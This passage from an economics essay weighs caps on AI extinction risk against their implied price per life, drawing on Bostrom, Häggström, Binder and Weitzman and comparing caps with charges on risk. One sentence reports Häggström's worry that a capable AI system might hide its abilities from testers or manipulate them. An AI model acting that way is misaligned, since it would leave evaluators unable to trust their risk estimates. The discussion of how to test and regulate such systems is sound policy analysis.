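He also considers a government that doesn't know the initial risk, which is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent. Researchers test the system each time they cut its risk by another fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Under the best policy, the government launches early after a run of passes and waits longer after failures. Across the eight scenarios in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the average risk at launch ranges from 4.2 to 20.6 per cent.

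These tests can reveal a very dangerous system but can't distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. They would be almost useless for enforcing a strict cap, because a system with a 1 per cent risk would pass 99 tests in 100, and one with a risk of one in a million would pass practically all of them.

### Who bears the cost of waiting

How much a person loses from a delay depends on their age and health. In the longevity model, if AI risk halves every two years, a person whose yearly chance of dying is 5 per cent should prefer a launch once the risk has fallen to about 12 per cent. The 1 per cent cap suits someone whose yearly chance of dying is about 0.4 per cent. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a launch, so an earlier launch would not make that person safer this year. For them, waiting is the best choice for now at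 any level of AI risk.

Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people should tend to prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. If a government gives extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of fairness recommend, it should accept a higher risk than the average person would choose. But many old people also care about their grandchildren, and Bostrom thinks concern for younger relatives and concern for older ones may roughly cancel out.

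Medical progress without superintelligence would reduce the harm from waiting. Bostrom gives the example of a 90 per cent fall in age-related decline within five years. Delaying superintelligence by 50 years would then harm existing people about as much as a delay of less than ten years at today's death rate. In the delay formula, a 90 per cent fall in deaths would cut the shadow price of a 1 per cent cap from 18 billion to 1.8 billion lives. That is well below the number of people alive, so the cap would be too lenient.

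### Counting future generations

Most earlier work on this tradeoff counted future people. In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile from an impersonal point of view if they reduced the risk of extinction. This view counts everyone who might live, including people who will exist only if humanity survives.

If the future lasts a billion years and each year is equally good, a one-year delay loses one billionth of its value, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves a hundredth of it. That reduction is therefore worth a delay of ten million years.

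We can also use the delay prices to calculate how long humanity's future would have to be for extinction to be as bad as each cap implies. The following figures assume that births continue at the current rate of about 130 million a year and that every life counts equally.

| Cap (risk halves every two years) | Implied price | Years of future births needed, in addition to people alive now |
|---|---|---|
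| 1 per cent | 18 billion lives | 75 |
| 0.1 per cent | 180 billion | 1,300 |
| One in a million | 180 trillion | 1.4 million |
| One in 100 million | 18 quadrillion | 140 million |

On an impersonal view, then, a shadow price of 180 trillion lives is not obviously extreme. If births continued at the present rate for a billion years, it would be more than 700 times too low. The lenient end of Russell's range, treated here as a one-off limit, would also be too lenient. A person who counts all future lives equally and expects a long future can reasonably call a one-in-a-million cap reckless if the only harm from delay is that people die during the wait.

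Discounting future lives reverses this conclusion. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, an endless series of 130 million births a year is worth only 13 billion lives today. Adding the people now alive gives a total that would justify a cap of about 0.8 per cent.

### Extinction from other causes

On the impersonal view, another drawback of a long wait is that humanity could go extinct from something else in the meantime. Bostrom expects well-designed superintelligence to reduce some of these dangers by helping to prevent wars and counter new biological weapons. A cap that covers only AI-caused extinction leaves out this benefit.

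Suppose dangers other than AI add up to a 4.9 per cent risk of extinction over the next century, or about 0.05 per cent a year. Superintelligence would remove those dangers, but launching it carries a one-off 2 per cent risk of extinction. A 1 per cent cap on AI-caused extinction forbids the launch, so the total risk stays at 4.9 per cent instead of falling to 2 per cent.

No positive price on extinction can justify refusing the launch. If the launch has other benefits worth B and extinction is a loss of L, launching is better than refusing by B + 0.029 × L, so a higher L strengthens the case for launching. The cap would match an expected-value rule only if L were negative, meaning that extinction was good.

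The result assumes that the AI risk stays at 2 per cent. If the risk is falling, a delay could still save humanity. Bostrom traces the rule for this case to a 2021 model by Binder, which balances a steady background risk against the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. If the background risk is h a year and the launch risk at time t is p(t), the chance that humanity gets through both is

e^(−ht) × (1 − p(t)).

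Waiting lowers the first factor and raises the second. The best time to launch is when the chance of a safe launch, 1 − p, is rising at a proportional rate equal to h. If AI risk falls at a continuous rate r, that happens when

p = h/(h + r).

With a background risk of 0.05 per cent a year and an AI risk that halves every two years, the best time is when the AI risk has fallen to about 0.14 per cent. The table compares this with other limits, starting from the hypothetical 2 per cent.

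| When to launch | Wait | AI risk at launch | Background risk during the wait | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | None | 2 per cent | None | 2 per cent |
| At a 1 per cent cap | 2 years | 1 per cent | 0.1 per cent | 1.1 per cent |
| At Binder's optimum | 7.6 years | 0.14 per cent | 0.38 per cent | 0.52 per cent |
| At a one-in-a-million cap | 29 years | 0.0001 per cent | 1.4 per cent | 1.4 per cent |
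| At a one-in-100-million cap | 42 years | 0.000001 per cent | 2.1 per cent | 2.1 per cent |
| Never (over a century) | 100 years | None | 4.9 per cent | 4.9 per cent |

Here the 1 per cent cap is too lenient, because another few years of work would make extinction less likely. The one-in-a-million cap is too strict, although it is still safer than an immediate launch. To justify that cap, a government would have to regard extinction caused by AI as about 1,400 times worse than extinction from any other cause. The value of a long future does not justify that ratio, since both kinds of extinction would destroy that future.

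On an impersonal view, this weakens the earlier case for very strict caps. Deaths during a delay are a tiny loss compared with a billion-year future, but the expected loss from a background risk of 0.05 per cent a year is not tiny. The best cap then depends mostly on how large the background risk is and how much of it AI would remove.

If the superforecasters' estimate for engineered pandemics, one in 625,000 a year, were the whole background risk, Binder's rule would put the launch at an AI risk of about one in 217,000. With the specialists' estimate of one in 4,375 a year, the launch would come at an AI risk of about one in 1,500. Both results still assume that the AI risk halves every two years.

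*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) describes the common claim that humanity is living through a "time of perils", after which it will be either secure or gone. In Bostrom's summary of an earlier paper by Aschenbrenner, faster growth can shorten this period and improve the chance of long-run survival, even if it raises near-term risk. A cap with a short time horizon would include the extra near-term risk but leave out the later gain in safety.

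A regulator could avoid the problem by capping the total extinction risk over a fixed period. In the 2 per cent example with no further safety progress, a 1 per cent cap on the century's total would rule out both launching and refusing. Under lexicographic safety first, the regulator would then approve the launch because it is the less risky option.

Total risk is also harder to estimate than AI risk alone, and developers would have a reason to exaggerate how well their systems protect against other dangers. Bostrom thinks that systems just short of superintelligence could make the world more dangerous by spreading the ability to build biological weapons or by provoking a major war. If a system with a 2 per cent risk left the other dangers unchanged, the century's total risk would rise from 4.9 to about 6.8 per cent. To keep the total at 4.9 per cent, the system would have to remove about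 40 per cent of the background risk.

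## Whether an extreme price counts against a cap

A one-in-a-million cap on extinction risk implies a price of about $122 billion per person if it blocks the hypothetical $1 quadrillion project at the limit. Critics can argue that the cap is too strict because it commits the government to a price that nobody would endorse if asked directly.

Economists have long argued this way about safety rules. In 1986 John Morrall, an economist at the White House budget office, ranked American safety rules by their cost per life saved. He estimated that a proposed limit on formaldehyde in workplaces would cost $72 billion per life. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling later showed that Morrall had discounted lives saved in the future and replaced some agencies' risk estimates with lower ones, both of which raised his cost estimates. The judges who struck down most of the American asbestos ban in 1991 also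 objected to spending tens of millions of dollars per life saved.

In the AI debate, Bostrom comes close to this argument, though he counts lives and doesn't calculate the price of a cap. He objects that people who call a one in ten risk of extinction intolerable consider only the risk and leave out what the world loses by refusing to take it.

### Which refusals have an extreme price

A cap implies different prices for different projects it forbids. Suppose the $1 quadrillion project carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction. Refusing it makes sense if extinction would cost at least $9 quadrillion, or about $1.1 million per person, which is well below a VSL of $10 million. With Russell's much larger estimate of AI's benefits, $13.5 quadrillion, the minimum would be about $15 million per person.

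An expected-value rule that used the $10 million VSL would also forbid the $1 quadrillion project at any risk above 1.2 per cent. The objection to the price therefore applies only to versions of the project with a risk between one in a million and 1.2 per cent, which the cap forbids but the expected-value rule allows.

Many people who want a strict cap think the risk from AI is far above this range. The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, puts the current risk of extinction in double-digit percentages. Anyone who agrees with him can support a one-in-a-million cap today without accepting an extreme price, because a 1 per cent cap would block the same projects. The extreme price matters only if safety research brings the risk below about 1 per cent and the one-in-a-million cap still blocks them.

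### Asking about prices and asking about probabilities

Most people would probably say that a one-in-a-million cap costs too much. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, a person would pay about $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death. Under the cap, each person gives up a $122,000 share of the project's benefits to avoid the same chance. Even someone who thought extinction a hundred times worse than their own death would pay only $1,000.

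People might give the opposite answer if asked about probabilities. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström imagines asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects most people to find the question outrageous and refuse even a 1 per cent chance, though he cites no survey. Under an expected-value rule, someone who gives up roughly 900 extra years of life to avoid that risk must count their own death as a loss of about 89,000 years. The refusal seems sensible when the question is about probability, but the price it implies seems absurd.

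Bostrom lists several reasons why people's stated preferences might not match their interests. They may care about a grandchild or future generations, or disagree about how dangerous AI is, and these are good grounds for refusing the risk. They may also misunderstand what is good for them or say what they think others want to hear, which would be grounds for distrusting their refusal. We can't tell from a refusal alone which of these reasons applies.

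The argument from price depends on people's reactions to prices being more reliable than their reactions to probabilities. At one in a million this seems right, because anyone can compare $10 with $122,000 and hardly anyone has a feel for such a small chance. At 1 per cent I would trust the two reactions about equally, since one chance in a hundred is easier to picture than $99 quadrillion.

### Häggström against Bostrom

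Bostrom compares AI development to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but without it the patient may have only months to live. Similarly, a government that refuses AI leaves people to die of age and disease. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that refusing AI does no harm. But surgery differs from AI development in that the patient risks only their own life and agrees to the operation first.

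Häggström finds Bostrom's paper alarming. He calls its restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown any reckless conclusion by saying he was working out where one moral view leads. He also objects that the models count years of life and mostly ignore what people want. Bostrom considers how much people care about their living relatives and friends, but this leaves out Häggström's concern for later generations. Finally, Häggström complains that the paper doesn't mention consent.

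Bostrom told other readers who raised similar points that the person-affecting view may be one component of a more complex and more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out. He also said that the patient in his comparison presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the tradeoffs can inform whoever decides about AI. He conceded that people may well quote the paper without its qualifications. In a preface to the online version, he adds that an overall judgement would have to consider other important factors.

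Häggström goes too far when he calls the results policy recommendations, because Bostrom says that his analysis alone does not support any. But his paper also states, without that qualification, that surgery is "the appropriate analogy", and a minister could easily take that as advice. Critics of caps who cite Bostrom's break-even probability of 97 per cent have to defend the person-affecting view themselves, since he doesn't.

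### Accepting the price

A defender of a strict cap can argue that the price is correct. Häggström cites an earlier estimate by Bostrom that, on conservative assumptions, 10^16 people could live on Earth in the future. At $10 million per life, losing them would cost $100 sextillion, which happens to be the price implied by a cap of one in 100 million on the $1 quadrillion project.

The same price should then apply to other decisions. A government that accepted it would value a one-in-a-million cut in the risk of extinction from asteroids or pandemics at $100 quadrillion, about a thousand years of world output. No government comes close to doing this. Governments may be wrong about the future, and none could pay such a sum, but a regulator who uses this price only for AI should explain why. Counting future generations also gives more weight to other dangers that AI might remove, which can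 make a very strict cap the riskier choice.

Häggström sympathises with the argument from future generations but now regards it as an "impractical detour", since AI might kill everyone alive within a few years. This reason is convincing if the risk is 10 per cent, but much less so if it is one in a million. He calculates that releasing a model with a one-in-a-million risk would kill 8,000 people on average. At $10 million a life, those deaths would cost $80 billion, so an expected-value rule would approve any release worth more than that.

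He takes the 8,000 deaths very seriously, but he won't forbid the release on that basis alone, because decision theorists disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. The same doubt applies to the implied price, which comes from dividing by a tiny probability. But this doubt does little to support a strict cap, because someone who gives less weight to tiny probabilities has less reason to forbid tiny risks.

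### Rights and consent

Other defenders of a cap refuse to discuss prices. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Stuart Russell said that governments were letting private companies play Russian roulette with every human being, which he called "a total dereliction of duty" (Bove 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). If exposing people to a deadly risk without their permission violates their rights, a large benefit to somebody else may not excuse it.

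Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling make a general case against pricing life in their 2004 book *Priceless*. They argue that money cannot meaningfully measure life and health, and that markets reveal little about whether one person may harm another. For example, economists often estimate the VSL from the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs, but a worker who accepts a risk for higher wages hasn't given a company permission to impose the same risk on strangers.

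Like Bostrom's simplest model, an implied price does not account for how gains and losses are distributed. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the probability of catastrophe to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A reader pointed out that the model would then favour a launch that was certain to kill 97 per cent of people, provided that the other 3 per cent lived for 1,400 years. The average would be 42 years, slightly more than the current 40. Bostrom replied that the model shows only whether life expectancy rises, not how the gains and losses are distributed.

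A cap makes a tradeoff even if nobody states a price. If the government refuses a project, some people stay poor and others die of diseases that AI might have cured. This is the usual answer to the rights argument, but it doesn't settle the question, because many people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them.

I think the more serious problem is that a right against risk can't be absolute. Häggström notes that even crossing a street has some chance of setting off events that end in global catastrophe, and he guesses the chance is above 10^-30. If every such risk violated people's rights, ordinary activities like this would be wrong. A defender of rights therefore has to pick a threshold for acceptable risk, and it is hard to see how to do that without asking what people would lose at each level.

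Perhaps the people at risk should pick the cap. Häggström finds the medical rule of informed consent hard to apply here, because giving everyone a veto would prohibit any project that affects many people, and without a veto a project would affect some people who never agreed to it. He therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his reply to Bostrom, he asks for a solid majority of the world's population.

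Consent of this kind determines who sets the limit, but the voters could still choose a lenient one. Häggström gives the example of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept an extinction risk of up to 2 per cent from continued AI development, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. For the $1 quadrillion project, a 2 per cent cap implies a price of about $6 million per person, less than the VSL. Häggström warns against allowing 2 per cent for each new model. After 35 releases at that level, humanity would more likely than not be extinct.

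Voters choosing between limits of 2 per cent and one in a million would want to know what each would cost them. The implied price would help them decide, even if they agreed with Ackerman and Heinzerling that it doesn't measure what a life is worth.

### Estimates that nobody trusts

A strict cap might also be a sensible response to bad estimates, and to developers who would talk themselves into accepting a higher risk without a limit fixed in advance. Koessler and colleagues suggest a larger margin of safety where the harm is greater and less reversible, and extinction is the extreme case of both.

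The margin would have to be very large to explain a one-in-a-million cap. For the $1 quadrillion project, the price falls to the VSL only if the true risk is about 12,000 times the estimate. An error that large is possible for a technology with so little history. But a margin of 12,000 would also stop an honest developer whose true risk was one in 100,000, while a dishonest developer might get past it by reporting a lower number.

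Independent estimates would deal with dishonesty more directly. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check companies' estimates or require outside assessors. They also suggest dividing a risk into steps. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much an AI system helps someone acquire a pathogen, while another estimates how much it helps them release it. An assessor who sees only one step would find it harder to manipulate the total to stay below the limit.

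Häggström doubts that current tests can support any such estimate. No finite set of tests covers every situation a system will meet, and a capable system might hide its abilities from the testers or manipulate them before they finish. If he is right, no developer can show that a system's risk is below one in a million, so the cap amounts to a ban.

The argument from price also relies on doubtful numbers, because estimates of the benefits often come from the developers' own forecasts. If a company overstates its project's benefits tenfold, the price implied by the cap is also ten times too high.

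Official guidance often says that benefits should not count once a risk is above the limit. Koessler and colleagues take this to mean that benefits shouldn't count when a regulator applies a limit, but think they should always count when it sets one. Under this sensible division, a regulator could work out the implied price once, using independent estimates of the benefits, and then refuse to reopen the question for each developer.

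### A cap that gives way

Conservation economists have an older design that sets a strict limit but makes an exception when the costs are very high. In 1952 Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a safe minimum standard, which would keep a species or other living resource above the level where its decline becomes irreversible. In 1978 Richard Bishop argued that society should follow the standard "unless the social costs are unacceptably large". He left that threshold to the political process.

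The United States added a similar exception to its Endangered Species Act in the same year. The Supreme Court had halted the nearly complete Tellico Dam in Tennessee to protect a small fish, because it found that Congress meant to save species whatever the cost. Congress then created a committee of senior officials that could grant exemptions. The committee refused to exempt the dam, which was a poor investment even ignoring the harm to the fish, and Congress passed a law to exempt it anyway. A formal exception process evidently doesn't guarantee that politicians will respect its decisions.

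For AI, Bishop's clause would work as a price ceiling if the regulator divided the cost by the risk. If the regulator instead looked only at the total cost and considered any loss above $500 trillion unacceptable, it would have to approve the $1 quadrillion project even at a 20 per cent risk of extinction. Refusing the project at that risk implies a price on extinction of only $4 quadrillion, or about $490,000 per person, so the refusal would not be extreme.

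If the shadow price has a ceiling, a cap of one in a million holds until the price reaches that ceiling, then loosens just enough to keep the price there. Suppose the ceiling is $82 quadrillion, which is the VSL of $10 million multiplied by the number of people alive. On the hypothetical square-root frontier, where the last units of safety are very expensive, the permitted risk rises to about 0.015 per cent, roughly 150 times the original cap. On the levelling frontier, the price never exceeds $20 quadrillion, so the cap stays at one in a million.

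Once the ceiling takes effect, the regulator follows an expected-value rule at that price, so a developer can again get permission to take more risk by promising larger benefits.

Someone also has to choose the ceiling. Maritime regulators faced a similar choice, so they calculated aviation's benefit per death, using company revenue to measure the benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues, who describe this method, warn that revenue would miss much of AI's benefit, such as basic scientific discoveries. A ceiling set this way would also leave out future generations, and a regulator who counted them might set it so high that the cap would never be relaxed.

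Many industries do the reverse and keep the upper limit fixed whatever it costs. Below that limit, an operator must keep reducing the risk until further cuts would cost far more than they are worth (officially, until the cost is "grossly disproportionate"). This leaves the price at the upper limit unbounded, but risk below the limit is no longer free to the operator, as it is under a simple cap.

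### A charge on risk

A regulator could also set the price directly and let developers choose the probability. If the charge is $82 quadrillion per catastrophe, a developer with a one-in-a-million risk pays $82 billion in advance. Developers who can cut their risk cheaply do so, and the others pay more or abandon the project. Every developer faces the same price, which equal caps don't achieve, and the price is extreme only if the regulator chooses an extreme one.

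In *Prices vs. Quantities*, published in 1974, the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when a charge does better than a limit. The regulator has to fix one or the other before learning how much it will cost firms to comply. The firms then learn their costs and respond. If the uncertainty shifts the cost of each extra unit of safety up or down, the expected advantage of a charge is approximately

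Δ = σ²(C″ + B″)/(2C″²).

Here σ² is the variance of that shift. C″ is how fast the cost of an extra unit of safety rises as firms add safety. B″ is how fast the benefit of an extra unit changes, and it is zero or negative. A limit is better when the benefit of extra safety falls faster than its cost rises, because getting the amount of safety wrong then does a lot of damage.

This favours a charge on the probability of a single catastrophe. If extinction is a loss of L, cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.001 × L whether the risk starts at 10 per cent or 1 per cent, so B″ is zero and Δ is positive.

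An example on the square-root frontier shows why. Suppose extinction costs $10 quadrillion, and the benefits are equally likely to turn out to be half or one and a half times the original level. The regulator can set either a 1 per cent cap, which is the best cap on average, or a charge of $10 quadrillion. The net values below are benefits minus the expected loss from extinction.

| Benefits (hypothetical) | Risk under the cap | Net value under the cap | Risk under the charge | Net value under the charge |
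|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the original level | 1 per cent | $0 | 0.25 per cent | $25 trillion |
| One and a half times | 1 per cent | $200 trillion | 2.25 per cent | $225 trillion |
| Average | 1 per cent | $100 trillion | 1.25 per cent | $125 trillion |

The charge is worth $25 trillion more on average, because developers take less risk when the benefits are small and more when they are large. It also lets the risk reach 2.25 per cent, which someone who rejects expected-value reasoning may find intolerable.

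### A loss that rises steeply

The result changes if the regulator can't measure the probability and has to control something else. Suppose experts score AI systems from 0 to 10 on their ability to act without supervision. Systems that score up to 6 carry a negligible risk of extinction, and higher-scoring systems carry a 20 per cent risk. Each point is worth either $20 trillion or $60 trillion to the developer and to society, and the regulator doesn't know which.

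With a charge of $40 trillion a point, the developer would build nothing if the benefit is low and a system that scores 10 if the benefit is high. That system would bring $600 trillion in benefits and an expected loss of $2 quadrillion, with extinction still valued at $10 quadrillion. No flat charge makes the developer stop at 6, because the developer always wants either the maximum score or nothing. The regulator's best flat charge is anything above $60 trillion a point, which prevents both the loss and the benefits because nobody builds a system. A limit of 6 would bring $120 trillion in benefits in the low case or $360 trillion in the high case, at almost no risk.

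Weitzman's formula favours a limit in this kind of case, because a small excess leads to a huge loss. The formula supports the capability thresholds AI companies already use, provided someone can tell roughly where the danger starts. It gives much less support to a strict cap on the probability itself.

Loss can also rise faster than the number of deaths. The Dutch nuclear rule that Koessler and colleagues describe makes the permitted probability a hundred times smaller when the number of deaths is ten times larger. Under that rule, a flat charge per death would be too low for the largest disasters, although a regulator could fix this by charging more per death as the toll rises.

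### Who would pay

Weitzman's comparison assumes that firms pay the charge. After an extinction, nobody would be left to collect it, and even a catastrophe with survivors could cost far more than any company owns. A developer worth $1 trillion that caused a loss of $82 quadrillion could lose at most $1 trillion, so it would behave as if the price of a catastrophe were about $122 per person.

Even after a smaller disaster, a court can't charge a company for damage it can't trace to that company. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) expects much of the harm from very advanced AI to be hard to trace to any one company. He observes that markets supply safety well when customers quickly see and suffer the effects of failure, as in aviation, but badly when the harm takes years to appear or falls on other people.

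Developers would therefore have to pay the charge before the launch. At $82 quadrillion per catastrophe, a project with a 1 per cent risk would owe $820 trillion, more than eight years of world output. The developer worth $1 trillion could afford a risk of at most one in 82,000, unless investors lent it more. A charge paid in advance would in effect cap large risks at a level set by the developer's wealth.

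Charging a developer for the whole expected loss could prevent projects that are worth their risk, because the developer usually earns only part of the benefit. If the developer of the $1 quadrillion project expected to keep 1 per cent of the benefit, or $10 trillion, it would go ahead only at a risk below about 0.012 per cent. Under an expected-value rule for society as a whole, the project could go ahead at a risk of up to 1.2 per cent.

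A regulator could combine a cap with a prepaid charge on any risk below the cap. If the cap were one in a million, a developer who cut its risk from that limit to one in ten million would save about $74 billion in charges, whereas under the cap alone it would save nothing. A developer who falsely reported the same improvement would save the same amount, so the regulator would still need its own estimate of the risk.
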